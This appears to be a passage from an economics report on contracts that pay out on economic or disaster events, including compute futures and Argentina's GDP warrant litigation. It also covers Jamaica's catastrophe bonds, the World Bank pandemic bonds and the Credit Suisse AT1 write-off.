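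Suppose a contract that pays $1 if unemployment exceeds 8% next year costs 5 cents. A worker could buy $50,000 of cover for $2,500, and the sellers would have to deposit the other $47,500. To cover a million workers, sellers would have to deposit $47.5 billion, more than three-quarters of the value of all catastrophe bonds outstanding at the end of 2025. Event contracts can help a few people hedge and give everyone a rough forecast, but the market for them is so small that it could hardly insure a country's workforce.

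Contracts on computing costs address a narrower risk. A data centre loses revenue if the rent for its AI chips falls, and a company renting the chips pays more if it rises, so the two have a reason to trade. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out futures, which fix a price now for a later date, on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. Each contract covers 730 hours, about a month's rental of one chip, and follows an index published by the data company Silicon Data.

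Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips and expects to earn $2 an hour from each. It sells 10,000 futures contracts for next month at that price. If an AI investment bust cuts the rent to $1.50, the data centre loses $3.65 million in revenue and gains the same amount on the futures. If the rent rises to $2.50, it earns an extra $3.65 million in revenue and loses that amount on the futures.

This hedge works only if the index follows the data centre's own rents. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) notes that prices vary by chip, location and contract terms, and that customers negotiate many large deals privately. A better chip could also make the H100 obsolete during a boom, and the contract would pay out even though there was no bust. If futures trade only a few months ahead, they cannot protect a lender whose loan depends on five years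 of rent.

CME planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, had praised the idea of a compute market (Kutler, 2026, *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*), but the agency extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues". *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive questioned the long review when Kalshi already offered a similar product. By 18 November, other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were also seeking approval (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

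### What the successful contracts have in common

Four features might explain which contracts sell: some party has to buy or sell them, outsiders trust the measure that determines the payout, the term is short, and the payouts are largely unrelated to the rest of the investor's wealth.

| Contract | Who has to take part | Measure | Usual term | Moves with other investments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
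| GDP warrants | Creditors of a government that cannot pay | The issuer's own GDP figures | 20 years or more | Yes |
| Catastrophe bonds | Nobody by law, but insurers need cover | Storm data or insured losses | About three years | Very little |
| Contingent convertibles | Banks that must raise capital | The bank's capital, or its regulator's judgment | Often no fixed end | Strongly |
| 2004 longevity bond | Nobody | Official death rates | 25 years | Very little |
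| Compute futures | Nobody | A private index of chip rents | About a month | Probably |

The first feature seems to matter most. GDP warrants and contingent convertibles lack the other three, yet governments and banks have issued them because one side had little choice. The longevity bond had a trusted measure and low correlation with shares but still did not sell. Swiss Re's short-term bond sold a year earlier, which suggests that the term also matters, although that bond covered the opposite risk and its sponsor needed the protection itself. There are too few cases to separate these explanations.

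A contract on the labour share would do poorly on three of the four. Official agencies publish the figure but revise it and disagree about its level. A large fall in the labour share might take a decade, and no law requires anyone to buy or sell the contract. It would do better than a GDP-linked bond on the fourth, because its natural sellers, the owners of AI shares, would owe the most when they were richest.

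## Disputes over GDP warrants in Argentina, Greece and Ukraine

The government that owes money on a GDP warrant usually also produces the statistic that determines whether it must pay. Holders of Argentina's warrants have been disputing that statistic in court since 2019, and the judgments show in detail how a contract on growth can go wrong.

### What Argentina promised

Argentina issued its warrants in 2005 and 2010 to encourage creditors to accept the restructuring of about $94 billion of defaulted debt. The euro-denominated warrants cover each calendar year from 2005 to 2034. Lord Justice Popplewell (2024), in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, sets out three conditions for a payment. Real GDP must exceed the figure for that year in a table in the contract (the level condition), and it must have grown faster than the table's figure did (the growth condition).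 The third is that total payments over the life of the warrant may not exceed 48% of its face value. The growth built into the table declines from 4.26% in 2005 to 3% a year from 2015 onward.

When GDP meets the conditions, holders share 5% of its excess over the table's figure. By 2013 Argentina's real GDP was about 491 billion pesos, against 373 billion in the table, so the excess made up 24% of GDP. The size of the payment depended on this accumulated excess, but whether holders received anything depended on growth in a single year. A tenth of a percentage point of growth could therefore determine whether they received more than a billion euros. In a GDP-linked bond whose coupon simply follows growth, the same difference would change the interest rate by a tenth of a point.

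Argentina's statistics agency, INDEC, publishes the GDP figures, and the Ministry of Economy calculates the payment. Its calculations bind warrant holders unless it acts in bad faith, commits wilful misconduct or makes an obvious error. Argentina paid in the years between 2006 and 2013 when growth met the conditions, according to the government's *Decreto 277/2024*, in the Boletín Oficial.

### How rebasing changed the growth rate

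To measure real GDP, Argentina's statisticians value each year's output at the prices of one fixed year, the base year, so that inflation is not counted as growth. When the base year goes out of date, they rebase, meaning they replace it with a more recent one. Rebasing also lets them count new products and use better data.

Rebasing can change the growth rate even if nobody disputes what the country produced. Suppose a country produces 90 units of grain and 10 units of computing, and each unit costs $1 in the old base year. Its GDP is $100. The next year it produces the same grain and 15 units of computing, so GDP is $105 and growth is 5%. If the statisticians switch to a newer base year in which grain still costs $1 but a unit of computing costs 20 cents, GDP is $92 in the first year and $93 in the second, and growth is 1.1%.

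Actual growth figures can differ by almost as much. According to figures cited by Popplewell, Argentina's economy grew by 6.76% in 2008 at 1993 prices but 3.10% at 2004 prices. In 1956 it shrank by 0.18% at 1950 prices but grew by 2.78% at 1960 prices.

Argentina was still using 1993 prices to calculate its GDP for 2012. The IMF had been pressing it since 2011 to update the base year, mainly because it thought the old method overstated GDP. INDEC published figures for the first three quarters of 2013 at 1993 prices, then in March 2014 switched to 2004 prices for the full year. The new figures showed growth of 2.93% in 2013. The table in the warrants required more than 3.22% for a payment, and in December 2014 the government announced that it would pay nothing.

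Measured at 1993 prices, Argentina's GDP grew by 4.9% in 2013, which would have been good for the warrant holders. Palladian Partners' *Application Notice* (2026), which four investment funds filed in London, gives GDP as 468.3 billion pesos in 2012 and 491.3 billion in 2013. The court accepted the 2013 figure.

### Two readings of the adjustment clause

The drafters had expected Argentina to rebase its GDP. If INDEC stops using 1993 prices, the contract requires each figure in the table to be multiplied by real GDP at the new prices divided by real GDP at 1993 prices. The two sides disagreed about which year's GDP to use in this fraction.

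Argentina argued that it should calculate the fraction once, for the last year measured at 1993 prices, and multiply the whole table by it. The funds argued that Argentina must calculate a new fraction for each year's figure. The table below applies both readings to the country that produces grain and computing, assuming that its contract requires growth of more than 3%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
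|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at old prices | 100 | 105 | 5% |
| GDP at new prices | 92 | 93 | 1.1% |
| Contract's table, before adjustment | 80 | 82.4 | 3% |
| Contract's table, one-off adjustment (both years × 0.92) | 73.6 | 75.8 | 3% |
| Contract's table, yearly adjustment (× 0.92, then × 0.886) | 73.6 | 73.0 | −0.8% |

GDP at new prices is above the level in the table in both versions, so payment depends on the growth condition. With the one-off adjustment, growth of 1.1% is below the required 3% and the country owes nothing, but with the yearly adjustment, 1.1% exceeds the threshold of −0.8% and the country must pay.

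The yearly reading always gives the same result as the old prices would have. For Argentina, it lowers the 2013 threshold from 3.22% to about 1.3%, well below measured growth of 2.93%. Guillermo Nielsen, the finance secretary who had led the 2005 restructuring and had since left government, wrote on Twitter in 2014 that the threshold was about 1.38% and that the warrants should pay.

Argentina stressed in court how absurd a negative growth threshold looks. Its expert, the economist Eduardo Borensztein, described a year in which GDP fell by 10% at new prices while the adjusted threshold was −10.1%, so Argentina would have to pay in a deep recession. The example works only if GDP grew by 3.3% at old prices in the same year, a gap of more than 13 percentage points between the two growth rates. In figures going back to 1950, the largest such gap between two base years was about 3.5 points.

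### Why the holders won in London

Mr Justice Picken ruled for the funds in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023), after a trial in the High Court in London. He awarded all holders of the euro warrants €1.33 billion for 2013, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities* (2024). Argentina appealed and lost in June 2024.

Popplewell relied mainly on the wording of the clause. It applies if INDEC uses another base year "at any time", which covers every year after a rebasing, not only the year of the change. The fraction refers to "such" year, and the only year the clause has mentioned by then is the one being adjusted. The denominator is always GDP at 1993 prices, even after a second or third rebasing, so Argentina's reading would have required the court to rewrite the clause.

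The judges did not think the yearly reading was economically better, and Popplewell accepted that Argentina's version might have been preferable in several ways. Tying payments to the 1993 economy until 2034 weakens the link between what Argentina owes and what it can collect in tax. But warrants are traded for years after they are issued, and a later buyer has little besides the text to rely on.

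Popplewell also took seriously the moral hazard in Argentina's reading. A one-off adjustment would have let the government influence how much it owed by choosing when to rebase. If INDEC had finished 2013 at the old prices and switched a year later, Argentina would have owed the payment even on its own reading. Contract law forbids the government to choose the date in bad faith or for an improper purpose, but it does not stop a government with two reasonable dates from picking the cheaper one.

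The funds had argued, as a fallback, that Argentina calculated its 2013 GDP in bad faith. Picken did not rule on this because he did not need to, but an Argentine newspaper, La Voz de San Justo, wrongly reported that the court had found manipulation. The IMF's complaints gave INDEC a legitimate reason to rebase GDP. When billions in payments depend on a debtor's own statistics, the contract invites suspicion even if the statisticians have done nothing wrong.

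Under the winning argument, payments depend on 1993 prices, so somebody has to keep calculating GDP at those prices. The experts agreed that no statistical agency had kept up an old series in this way. The White House Council of Economic Advisers had suggested in 2004 that governments with GDP-linked debt could maintain a separate series on the old method until the debt matured. In a paper that year, Borensztein and Paolo Mauro, whose simulations had supported GDP-linked bonds, proposed ignoring data revisions after a fixed date. Borensztein later became Argentina's expert, and the funds used the paper against Argentina.

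### A new dispute about the old method

In June 2023 Picken ordered Argentina to publish GDP at 1993 prices for every year from 2014, using a method as close as possible to the one INDEC used for 2006 to 2012. INDEC published the first figures in July 2024. On those figures Argentina owes nothing for any year from 2014 to 2024.

The funds say that the new series does not follow the old method. It puts 2013 GDP at 429.2 billion pesos, 12.6% below the figure the court accepted. Compared with INDEC's 2012 figure, this implies that the economy shrank by more than 8% in 2013, a recession Argentina has never reported. The new series also grows at almost the same rate each year as GDP at 2004 prices, which the funds take as a sign that INDEC adapted the 2004-price series. Argentina's lawyers reply that the old method overstated growth and that the new figures are the most accurate available. That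 may be true, but the court asked for figures calculated with the old method.

The starting level matters because the warrants pay only if GDP exceeds the level set in the table. INDEC puts 2023 GDP at 431.8 billion pesos, only 0.6% above its new figure for 2013. If the series started from the court's 2013 figure and grew at the same rates, 2023 GDP would be about 494 billion, just short of the 501 billion required for a payment. By the same method, the funds calculate that GDP passed the table's level in 2017, 2021 and 2022.

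On 13 March 2026, funds holding Argentina's euro-denominated GDP warrants asked the High Court to rule that Argentina owes payments for at least three years, including 2017. The funds estimate the sum at €1.58 billion including interest, according to their law firm, Quinn Emanuel (*Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants*, 2026). Their case for 2017 is the weakest of the three, because the new series from INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, shows growth just short of the payment threshold that year. The funds rely on a private economist's index to argue that growth passed it.

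This claim is separate from the judgment for 2013, which is final. Buenos Aires Times' *Milei officials rage at opponents as UK court rules against Argentina* reports that Argentina had 45 days to pay after its last appeal in Britain failed, but it did not pay. The trustee collected €313.9 million from a bank's letter of credit that Argentina had been required to provide as a condition of appealing. About €1.6 billion, including interest, was still unpaid in March 2026. For 2013, holders have therefore received only the money that a court made Argentina set aside in advance, which supports the case for collateral in any contract with a government.

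The funds have been looking for other assets. An English court ordered Argentina to disclose its foreign bank accounts and oil contracts, according to the newspaper El Cronista, while Argentina has asked a court in Washington, D.C. not to recognise the London judgment. A settlement of that judgment is possible. Maza (2026), in *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente*, reported in June that Argentina had settled with two other creditors, which the IMF had wanted done before talks on the London judgment resumed.

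### Why holders lost in New York

Other funds, led by Aurelius Capital, sued Argentina in New York over the same missed payment and lost. The courts decided the case without considering Argentina's reading of the adjustment clause.

The warrants contain a no-action clause, which bars a holder from suing alone. The holder must first ask the trustee, the bank that represents all holders, to bring the case, and holders of at least 25% of the securities must join the request. Ordinary bondholders can skip this step when suing for unpaid principal or interest, and Aurelius argued that this exception also covered payments on the warrants. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed in *Argentine GDP-Linked Securities Litigation* (July 2025). It reasoned that these payments are neither principal, which is a debt, nor interest, which is the price of borrowing money, because Argentina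 might never have owed anything on the warrants.

The feature that makes these contracts state-contingent thus deprived their holders of a right that ordinary lenders have. The same rule would be harder on workers who held a contract on the labour share, because a hedge fund can find other large holders to join its request, while thousands of households with small stakes would struggle to reach the 25% threshold.

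A second New York case concerns the years after 2013. The suit alleged at least $5 billion in missed payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Fails to Stop Suit Over GDP-Linked Securities Payments* (2025). In September 2025 Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the claims of nine hedge funds under the no-action clause and ruled that the trustee had filed its claims for 2014 to 2016 too late. The trustee can still pursue later years, according to *S&C Obtains Dismissal of Claims for Argentina in Litigation Over GDP-Linked Securities* (2025), a notice by Argentina's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell. Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities* (2026) reports that Aurelius and other funds refiled their own case in January 2026, saying that they now had the support of 25% of holders. Holders of near-identical warrants have so far won in London and lost in New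 York, which makes any future warrant harder to price.

### Rebounds and Ukraine's warrants

Argentina's growth condition was met in 2021 and 2022, even on INDEC's new figures, because output was recovering from the pandemic slump. The level condition exists for such recoveries and prevents payment until output has caught up with the path in the table, however fast it is growing.

Ukraine's 2015 warrants have a much weaker safeguard, a fixed requirement that GDP exceed $125.4 billion. If a war cut a country's GDP from $200 billion to $140 billion and the economy then grew by 10%, GDP would be $154 billion, still 23% below its prewar level. Ukraine's formula takes a share of all growth above 3%, so the country would owe 2.55% of GDP, or about $3.9 billion. The limit of 1% of GDP that applied from 2021 to 2025 would reduce this to about $1.5 billion.

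Ukraine's economy collapsed after Russia's invasion in 2022, so growth in the early years of recovery can trigger payments on its warrants as if it were prosperity. The drafters of the 2015 contract could hardly have been expected to plan for a war on that scale, but they could have protected the country by requiring GDP to pass its previous peak before any payment. An AI contract needs the same protection, because a fast recovery from an investment bust could otherwise be mistaken for an AI boom. The terms of the 2026 bet on explosive growth rule out this confusion.

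From 2026, Ukraine's formula has no yearly cap on payments. If the economy grew 10% a year during reconstruction, the government would owe 2.55% of GDP every year while it needed the money for power stations and housing. Both sides know that the government might then refuse to pay, so holders have a reason to accept less and the government has a reason to offer a swap before payments come due. An uncapped warrant is therefore worth less than its formula suggests, especially in an AI boom, when the payments would be largest.

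Argentina's experience shows that capping a warrant's payments does not guarantee that the issuer will pay. The 48% cap limits total payments over thirty years, but a payment of more than €1.3 billion still depended on one year's growth rate. An annual cap would have reduced the amount at stake in 2013.

### The price of ending a warrant early

Greece's 2012 warrants cap payments at 1% of face value. If growth passed the set rate by 20 points, a holder with €100 of warrants would receive €1 instead of the €30 due under the formula without the cap. This protects the treasury in a boom but leaves the holder with almost no hedge against one.

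Investors and the government can also disagree about the value of a capped warrant when the government wants to end it early. For example, a warrant might have 15 years left and pay at most €1 a year. At a 5% discount rate, it is worth about €5.20 to an investor who expects the full payment in half of those years, and about €1 to a finance ministry that expects it in one year out of ten.

Letting the government buy back warrants at the market price favours the government. At the premium of 8.7 points that Igan and colleagues measured for the Greek warrants' third to fifth years, the investor's €5.20 falls to about €3.10, so the government could end the contract for 40% less than the holder expected to collect. Holders would object, even though the market had set the price. Drafters can avoid this dispute by fixing the buyback price, or a formula for it, in the contract.

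### Why AI would make rebasing more common

International guidance recommends rebasing every five to ten years. Popplewell lists the changes that make it necessary, including better computers and mobile phones, the growth of e-commerce, and products that did not exist in the base year. Transformative AI would bring such changes much faster, so a base year would go out of date sooner.

Suppose AI services make up 10% of a country's output, their quantity doubles in a year, and their price falls by 90%, while everything else stays the same. The economy grows by 10% at the first year's prices and by 1.1% at the second year's. A contract that paid when growth passed 5% would pay under the first measure but not the second. The United States and the United Kingdom avoid a fixed base year by updating the prices every year, a method called chain linking. The US version averages the two results, which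 gives about 5.5% here. Chain linking removes disputes over when to change the base year, though AI prices would remain hard to measure.

New methods can also raise the measured level of GDP. When Argentina moved from 1993 to 2004 prices, it counted a wider range of goods and services and made other changes of method, which together raised measured GDP by about 27%, separately from inflation. A contract might pay if real GDP rises to 50% above its current level. If statisticians then began counting AI services that the figures had missed, and this raised measured GDP by 27%, the economy would have to grow by only another 18% to trigger the contract. The new figure might be more accurate, but the revision itself would not make the workers or taxpayers on either side of the contract any richer.

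Freezing the method at signing prevents this. There is a precedent in British inflation-linked government bonds, which still follow the Retail Price Index although the government now prefers another measure. But a frozen method would leave out more of the economy each year, so a contract signed in 2026 might not reflect much of the boom it was written for.

Alternatively, a contract can allow the method of measuring GDP to change and convert its thresholds each time, as Argentina's does. The conversion requires measuring one period with both methods, and someone other than the debtor should do it. The London court left the conversion to INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, and three years later the two sides were arguing about whether INDEC had followed the court's order.

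## How catastrophe bonds, pandemic bonds and contingent convertibles paid out

Argentina's warrant holders depend on a debtor that calculates the trigger and keeps the money until payment is due. Catastrophe bonds give both jobs to other parties. An insurer that sponsors one usually sets up a special-purpose company, a separate firm that only runs the bond. The company sells the bond to investors, and a trustee invests the proceeds, known as the collateral, in safe short-term securities that the insurer's creditors cannot claim. Investors receive the insurer's yearly premium plus the interest on the collateral. On a $100 million bond with a 7% premium and 4% interest, they collect a coupon of $11 million a year.

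After a disaster, the sponsor files a notice. A calculation agent, usually a firm that models catastrophes, then compares official data with the trigger. If the event qualifies, the trustee sells collateral and sends the money to the sponsor.

The World Bank issues Jamaica's bonds itself rather than through a special-purpose company. As the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) explains, the bank also signs an insurance contract with Jamaica on terms that mirror the bond. Jamaica pays its premium to the bank, and the bank owes Jamaica any payout. Jamaica faces very little counterparty risk because the World Bank has the highest possible credit rating.

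### Jamaica's two hurricanes

Jamaica's 2024 bond provided $150 million of cover over four hurricane seasons. Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024* lists an expected loss of 1.5% and a premium of 7% a year. Jamaica therefore paid $10.5 million a year for cover with an expected payout of $2.25 million a year. Donors had paid the premium on Jamaica's first bond, issued in 2021.

The trigger depended on central pressure, the air pressure at the middle of a storm, which falls as the storm strengthens. The designers divided the island and the sea around it into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. If a storm crossed a box with a pressure below the threshold, the bond would pay at least 30% of its principal, or $45 million, and more on a sliding scale for stronger storms. If, for illustration, the scale in one box ran from 30% at 950 millibars to 100% at 910, Jamaica would receive $45 million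 at 950 and about $2.6 million more for each further millibar the pressure fell. Argentina's warrants had a similar jump in payout at their growth threshold.

Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024. It crossed six of the bond's boxes, but its pressure was too high in all of them to trigger a payout (Insurance Journal, *Catastrophe Bonds Dodge Losses After Beryl Hits Jamaica*, 2024). Artemis tracked readings that rose from 959 to 965 millibars, a sign that the storm was weakening. Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that the bond would have paid at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

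The near miss angered critics. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the World Bank and the IMF, said the lack of a payout severely hampered Jamaica's recovery (*Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay*, 2024). Meanwhile, investors in catastrophe bonds were earning about 15% a year, after earning 20% in 2023 (Fortune, *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond*, 2024).

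Meenan thinks the bond worked as it should. Its designers intended it for storms that strike about once in 43 years, while Beryl was only the fifth most costly in 25 years relative to GDP. The storm caused about $200 million of damage, or 1.1% of GDP, and the government had to cover between $85 million and the whole amount. A regional insurer automatically paid the government $26.9 million, and the government could have borrowed another $207 million from a credit line it had arranged in advance. On this view the bond resembled car insurance with a large excess, which pays only for serious damage.

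Beryl still fits the plain definition of basis risk, because Jamaica had a loss and the bond paid nothing. But Meenan's comparison of frequencies is persuasive. If storms like Beryl come once in five years and the bond paid $45 million for each, they would add $9 million a year to its average payout, four times what it was expected to pay under its existing terms. Jamaica's premium would have risen by at least that much. Meenan also cites the finance ministry's statement that it never expected every storm to trigger every instrument. This is weaker evidence, because a government that has just bought a bond has a reason to defend the purchase.

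Fifteen months later, on 28 October 2025, Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica directly with a central pressure of 892 millibars. The calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, took nine days to confirm that the bond would pay in full. It used the storm's path and pressure as reported by the US National Hurricane Center (World Bank, 2025), so nobody had to inspect buildings first. Artemis expected the money to reach Jamaica by 1 December. By then the government had paid roughly $15 million in premiums, and it received $150 million.

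The World Bank (2025) estimated the damage at $8.8 billion, or 41% of Jamaica's GDP. The regional insurer paid about $92 million on top of the bond's payout (World Bank, *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane*, 2025), but together the two payments covered less than 3% of the damage. Insuring all of it at the 2024 price would have cost Jamaica about $616 million a year, nearly 3% of its GDP. Governments need not insure private houses and factories, but these figures show how a country can be left with most of its losses even when a bond's trigger works perfectly.

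Investors kept buying Jamaica's catastrophe bonds after losing all their principal on the 2024 bond. In May 2026 the World Bank sold a replacement with $200 million of cover to 25 investors, compared with 15 in 2024. The premium was 6.75% for an expected loss of 2.48%. That is 2.7 times the expected loss, compared with 4.7 times for the 2024 bond, so the new bond was cheaper for the risk it covered. Part of the difference may come from a change of modelling firm, because the expected loss is the modeller's estimate.

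Mexico has similar bonds. In June 2025 Hurricane Erick approached its Pacific coast with an estimated pressure only a couple of millibars above the trigger on a $175 million bond, according to Artemis' *Major hurricane Erick puts Mexico parametric Pacific coast IBRD cat bond on-watch* (2025). When the gap is that small, whether the bond pays out can depend on which pressure estimate the contract uses. A trigger based on an outside measurement is therefore still subject to measurement error, even though the debtor can't influence it.

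### The pandemic bonds

A hurricane crosses Jamaica in hours, but a pandemic develops over months, so designers of a pandemic trigger must decide how much evidence to wait for before a payout.

The World Bank set up its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after an Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2013 and 2016. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged pandemic swaps, in which investors don't buy a bond first but promise to pay if a pandemic occurs. The money would go to the world's poorest countries to help prevent outbreaks from becoming pandemics, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*.

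The pandemic bonds paid out only if an outbreak met conditions on its size, its growth and its spread across countries. These conditions made a false alarm less likely, but they also excluded some serious outbreaks. The Ebola epidemic that began in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the bonds paid nothing because it stayed almost entirely within that country.

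Covid-19 eventually met every payout condition of the World Bank's pandemic bonds. The growth condition was the last to be met, according to Artemis' *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m*. Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* describes it as a requirement that cases grow exponentially in poor countries.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
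| 31 December 2019 | Outbreak begins to attract international attention |
| 3 March 2020 | World Bank announces up to $14 billion of other emergency finance |
| 31 March | Growth in cases meets the last condition |
| 16–17 April | AIR Worldwide confirms that the bonds and swaps must pay |
| 27 April | World Bank allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries |
| Mid-May | Bond investors' money falls due |

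*Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (ProgramBusiness, 2020) reports that investors in the pandemic bonds lost $132.5 million, about 41% of their principal, and that other funds supplied $63.3 million. The $195.8 million total was the maximum that the terms allowed for a coronavirus, and averaged about $3 million per country.

Disaster-aid specialists criticised the delay, and the World Bank's ordinary lending shows why. The bonds were meant to provide fast finance, but according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020), the bank announced its $14 billion lending package four weeks before the growth condition was met and approved the first projects on 2 April. The package was also about seventy times the size of the bonds' payout.

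The payment was not obviously late relative to the epidemics in the poorest countries, which had reported 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total, when the trigger conditions were met (World Bank 2020). But reported cases depend on testing. An epidemic in a country with few laboratories may seem slow until the hospitals are full, so a trigger that requires growth in reported cases can delay money where health systems are weakest.

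The World Bank's best defence of its pandemic bonds is that everyone knew the terms of the cover, and investors lost the full amount due for a coronavirus once the conditions were met. This answers the suspicion that investors evaded a debt, but it does little to justify the design. Money that arrives only after proof of wide spread and rapid growth comes too late to stop an outbreak from becoming a pandemic.

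An earlier trigger would have cost more. Suppose a severe pandemic occurs once in 50 years, but early signs of one appear once in five years. A bond that pays in full at the first signs has an expected loss of 20% a year, compared with 2% for a bond that pays only once a severe pandemic is confirmed. A bond that paid 5% of its principal at the first signs and the other 95% on confirmation would have an expected loss of about 2.9% a year, and health officials would have some money while they could still contain the disease.

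The World Bank closed the facility on 30 April 2021. The Pandemic Fund, which the bank has hosted since 2022, mostly gives poorer countries grants for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers before an outbreak. These grants need no payout trigger, but the money is spent whether or not a pandemic comes.

### How contingent convertibles absorb losses

Contingent convertibles use two kinds of trigger. The first is the bank's capital ratio, the shareholders' capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. Under Basel III the bonds must absorb losses if this ratio falls below 5.125%, and British regulators require a trigger of at least 7%, as Slaughter and May's *AT1 Write-Down and Conversion Triggers* (2023) explains. (Bankers call these bonds Additional Tier 1, or AT1.)

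A bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, $14 billion of shareholders' capital and $3 billion of contingent convertibles has a capital ratio of 7%. A loss of $4 billion cuts its capital to $10 billion and the ratio to 5%. If the bonds are the kind that the bank writes off, its debts fall by $3 billion, which raises shareholders' capital to $13 billion and the ratio to 6.5%. The bank then has more room for further losses.

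A write-off benefits the shareholders, even though they owned the bank when it lost the money. Conversion is better for bondholders. If the bank had 1 billion shares and turned the $3 billion of bonds into shares at $5 each, the bondholders would receive 600 million new shares and own 37.5% of the bank. The value of those shares depends on the share price, which will be low in any crisis bad enough to cause a conversion.

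The second trigger is a judgment by the regulator that the bank is about to fail, or would have failed without public support. Slaughter and May expect many banks to reach that point before their capital ratio falls to the threshold. Depositors can withdraw their money in days, while losses take months to appear in accounts. In Britain and the European Union, legislation gives the regulator the power to write off the bonds and requires shareholders to bear losses first. Swiss banks wrote the trigger into the bond contracts, which did not require shareholders to bear losses first.

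### Credit Suisse

In March 2023 customers were withdrawing money from Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, so quickly that the government arranged its sale to the other, UBS. On 19 March the government announced the sale, guaranteed emergency loans from the central bank, and amended an emergency decree to let the financial regulator, FINMA, order a write-off. FINMA gave the order the same day, and Credit Suisse wrote off all its contingent convertibles, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs.

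FINMA (2023) explained that the contracts required a complete write-off in a "viability event", in particular if the government granted extraordinary support. FINMA considered this condition met because the government had guaranteed the emergency loans. It also relied on the emergency decree.

UBS paid 3 billion francs to Credit Suisse's shareholders, who would normally lose everything before bondholders lost anything. If bondholders had ranked first, that sum would have covered 18% of their claims. According to *Swiss regulator gives information about Credit Suisse bond writedown* (2023), prices fell sharply across the $275 billion market for such bonds on the Monday, as investors elsewhere wondered whether their own bonds ranked below shares.

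About 3,000 bondholders appealed, and on 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for them in a test case. According to the court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025), Credit Suisse met its capital requirements on the day of the write-off but lacked liquidity, the cash to pay depositors who wanted to leave. The public support addressed that shortage. Writing off a bond brings in no cash, so the judges concluded that the contractual trigger had not occurred. They also found that Swiss law gave FINMA no clear power to take the bondholders' property, and that the emergency decree was unconstitutional.

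The wording of the contract mattered, as it had in the London case over Argentina's warrants. The judges interpreted unclear terms against Credit Suisse, which had issued the bonds. The evidence also included an email of 19 March in which the bank stated that the terms did not permit a write-off.

A legal commentary, CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), objects that the distinction between capital and liquidity is too neat for a bank in this condition. Customers were leaving because they feared further losses, and the bank could not have raised the capital to reassure them. The 16 billion franc write-off and a 9 billion franc government guarantee also made the deal acceptable to UBS. Without the write-off, the commentary argues, the government would have had to guarantee more or the merger would have failed. This argument strongly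 supports the write-off's usefulness but gives less support to the claim that the bondholders had agreed to it.

The court did not decide whether the bondholders should get anything back. The bonds had traded at about 30% of face value before the weekend, which would put the loss at around 5 billion francs instead of the full 16.5 billion. It might be lower still if the bonds would have been worthless without the rescue. It is also unclear who would pay. UBS acted on an official order, so FINMA or the Swiss government might have to, and taxpayers could then bear part of the cost years after the contract protected them in 2023.

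FINMA and UBS appealed the ruling to the Federal Supreme Court. The ruling has no effect while the appeal is pending (Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*), and the lower court has suspended the other 360 or so proceedings. In March 2026 the Supreme Court refused three investors access to files on the discussions between FINMA and UBS (Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026)). Another group of investors, claiming about $370 million, lost in New York in July because American courts have no jurisdiction over Switzerland when it acts as a regulator (Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026)).

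Two later Supreme Court decisions favoured the government in related cases. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) describes one that upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue. In the other, announced in October 2026, the judges allowed the government to cancel bonuses for Credit Suisse managers and criticised the Federal Administrative Court for reading the law too narrowly. The bond case was still pending on 22 October (*Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, Bilanz, 2026). The bonus ruling gives FINMA some encouragement because the same lower court had decided the bond case. But the bond case also depends on whether a contractual trigger had occurred, which was not at issue in the bonus case.

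### Speed against certainty

| Case | What decided the payout | Time from event to decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica, Beryl | Pressure and path of the storm | Days | No payout; damage of about $200 million |
| Jamaica, Melissa | Pressure and path of the storm | Nine days | $150 million; damage of $8.8 billion |
| Pandemic bonds and swaps | Size, spread and growth of the outbreak | About 15 weeks | $195.84 million for 64 countries |
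| Credit Suisse | The regulator's judgment | The weekend of the rescue | 16.5 billion francs written off; still in court |

FINMA acted fastest, and its decision is the only one in the table that a court has overturned. It could respond to a bank run that had not shown up in any capital ratio, but it then had to persuade judges that the contract and the law allowed its decision. Jamaica's trigger left much less to dispute because payment did not depend on why a storm had formed or whether the government needed the money. In exchange, Jamaica accepted some basis risk, and the public complaints after Beryl were about the bond's design.

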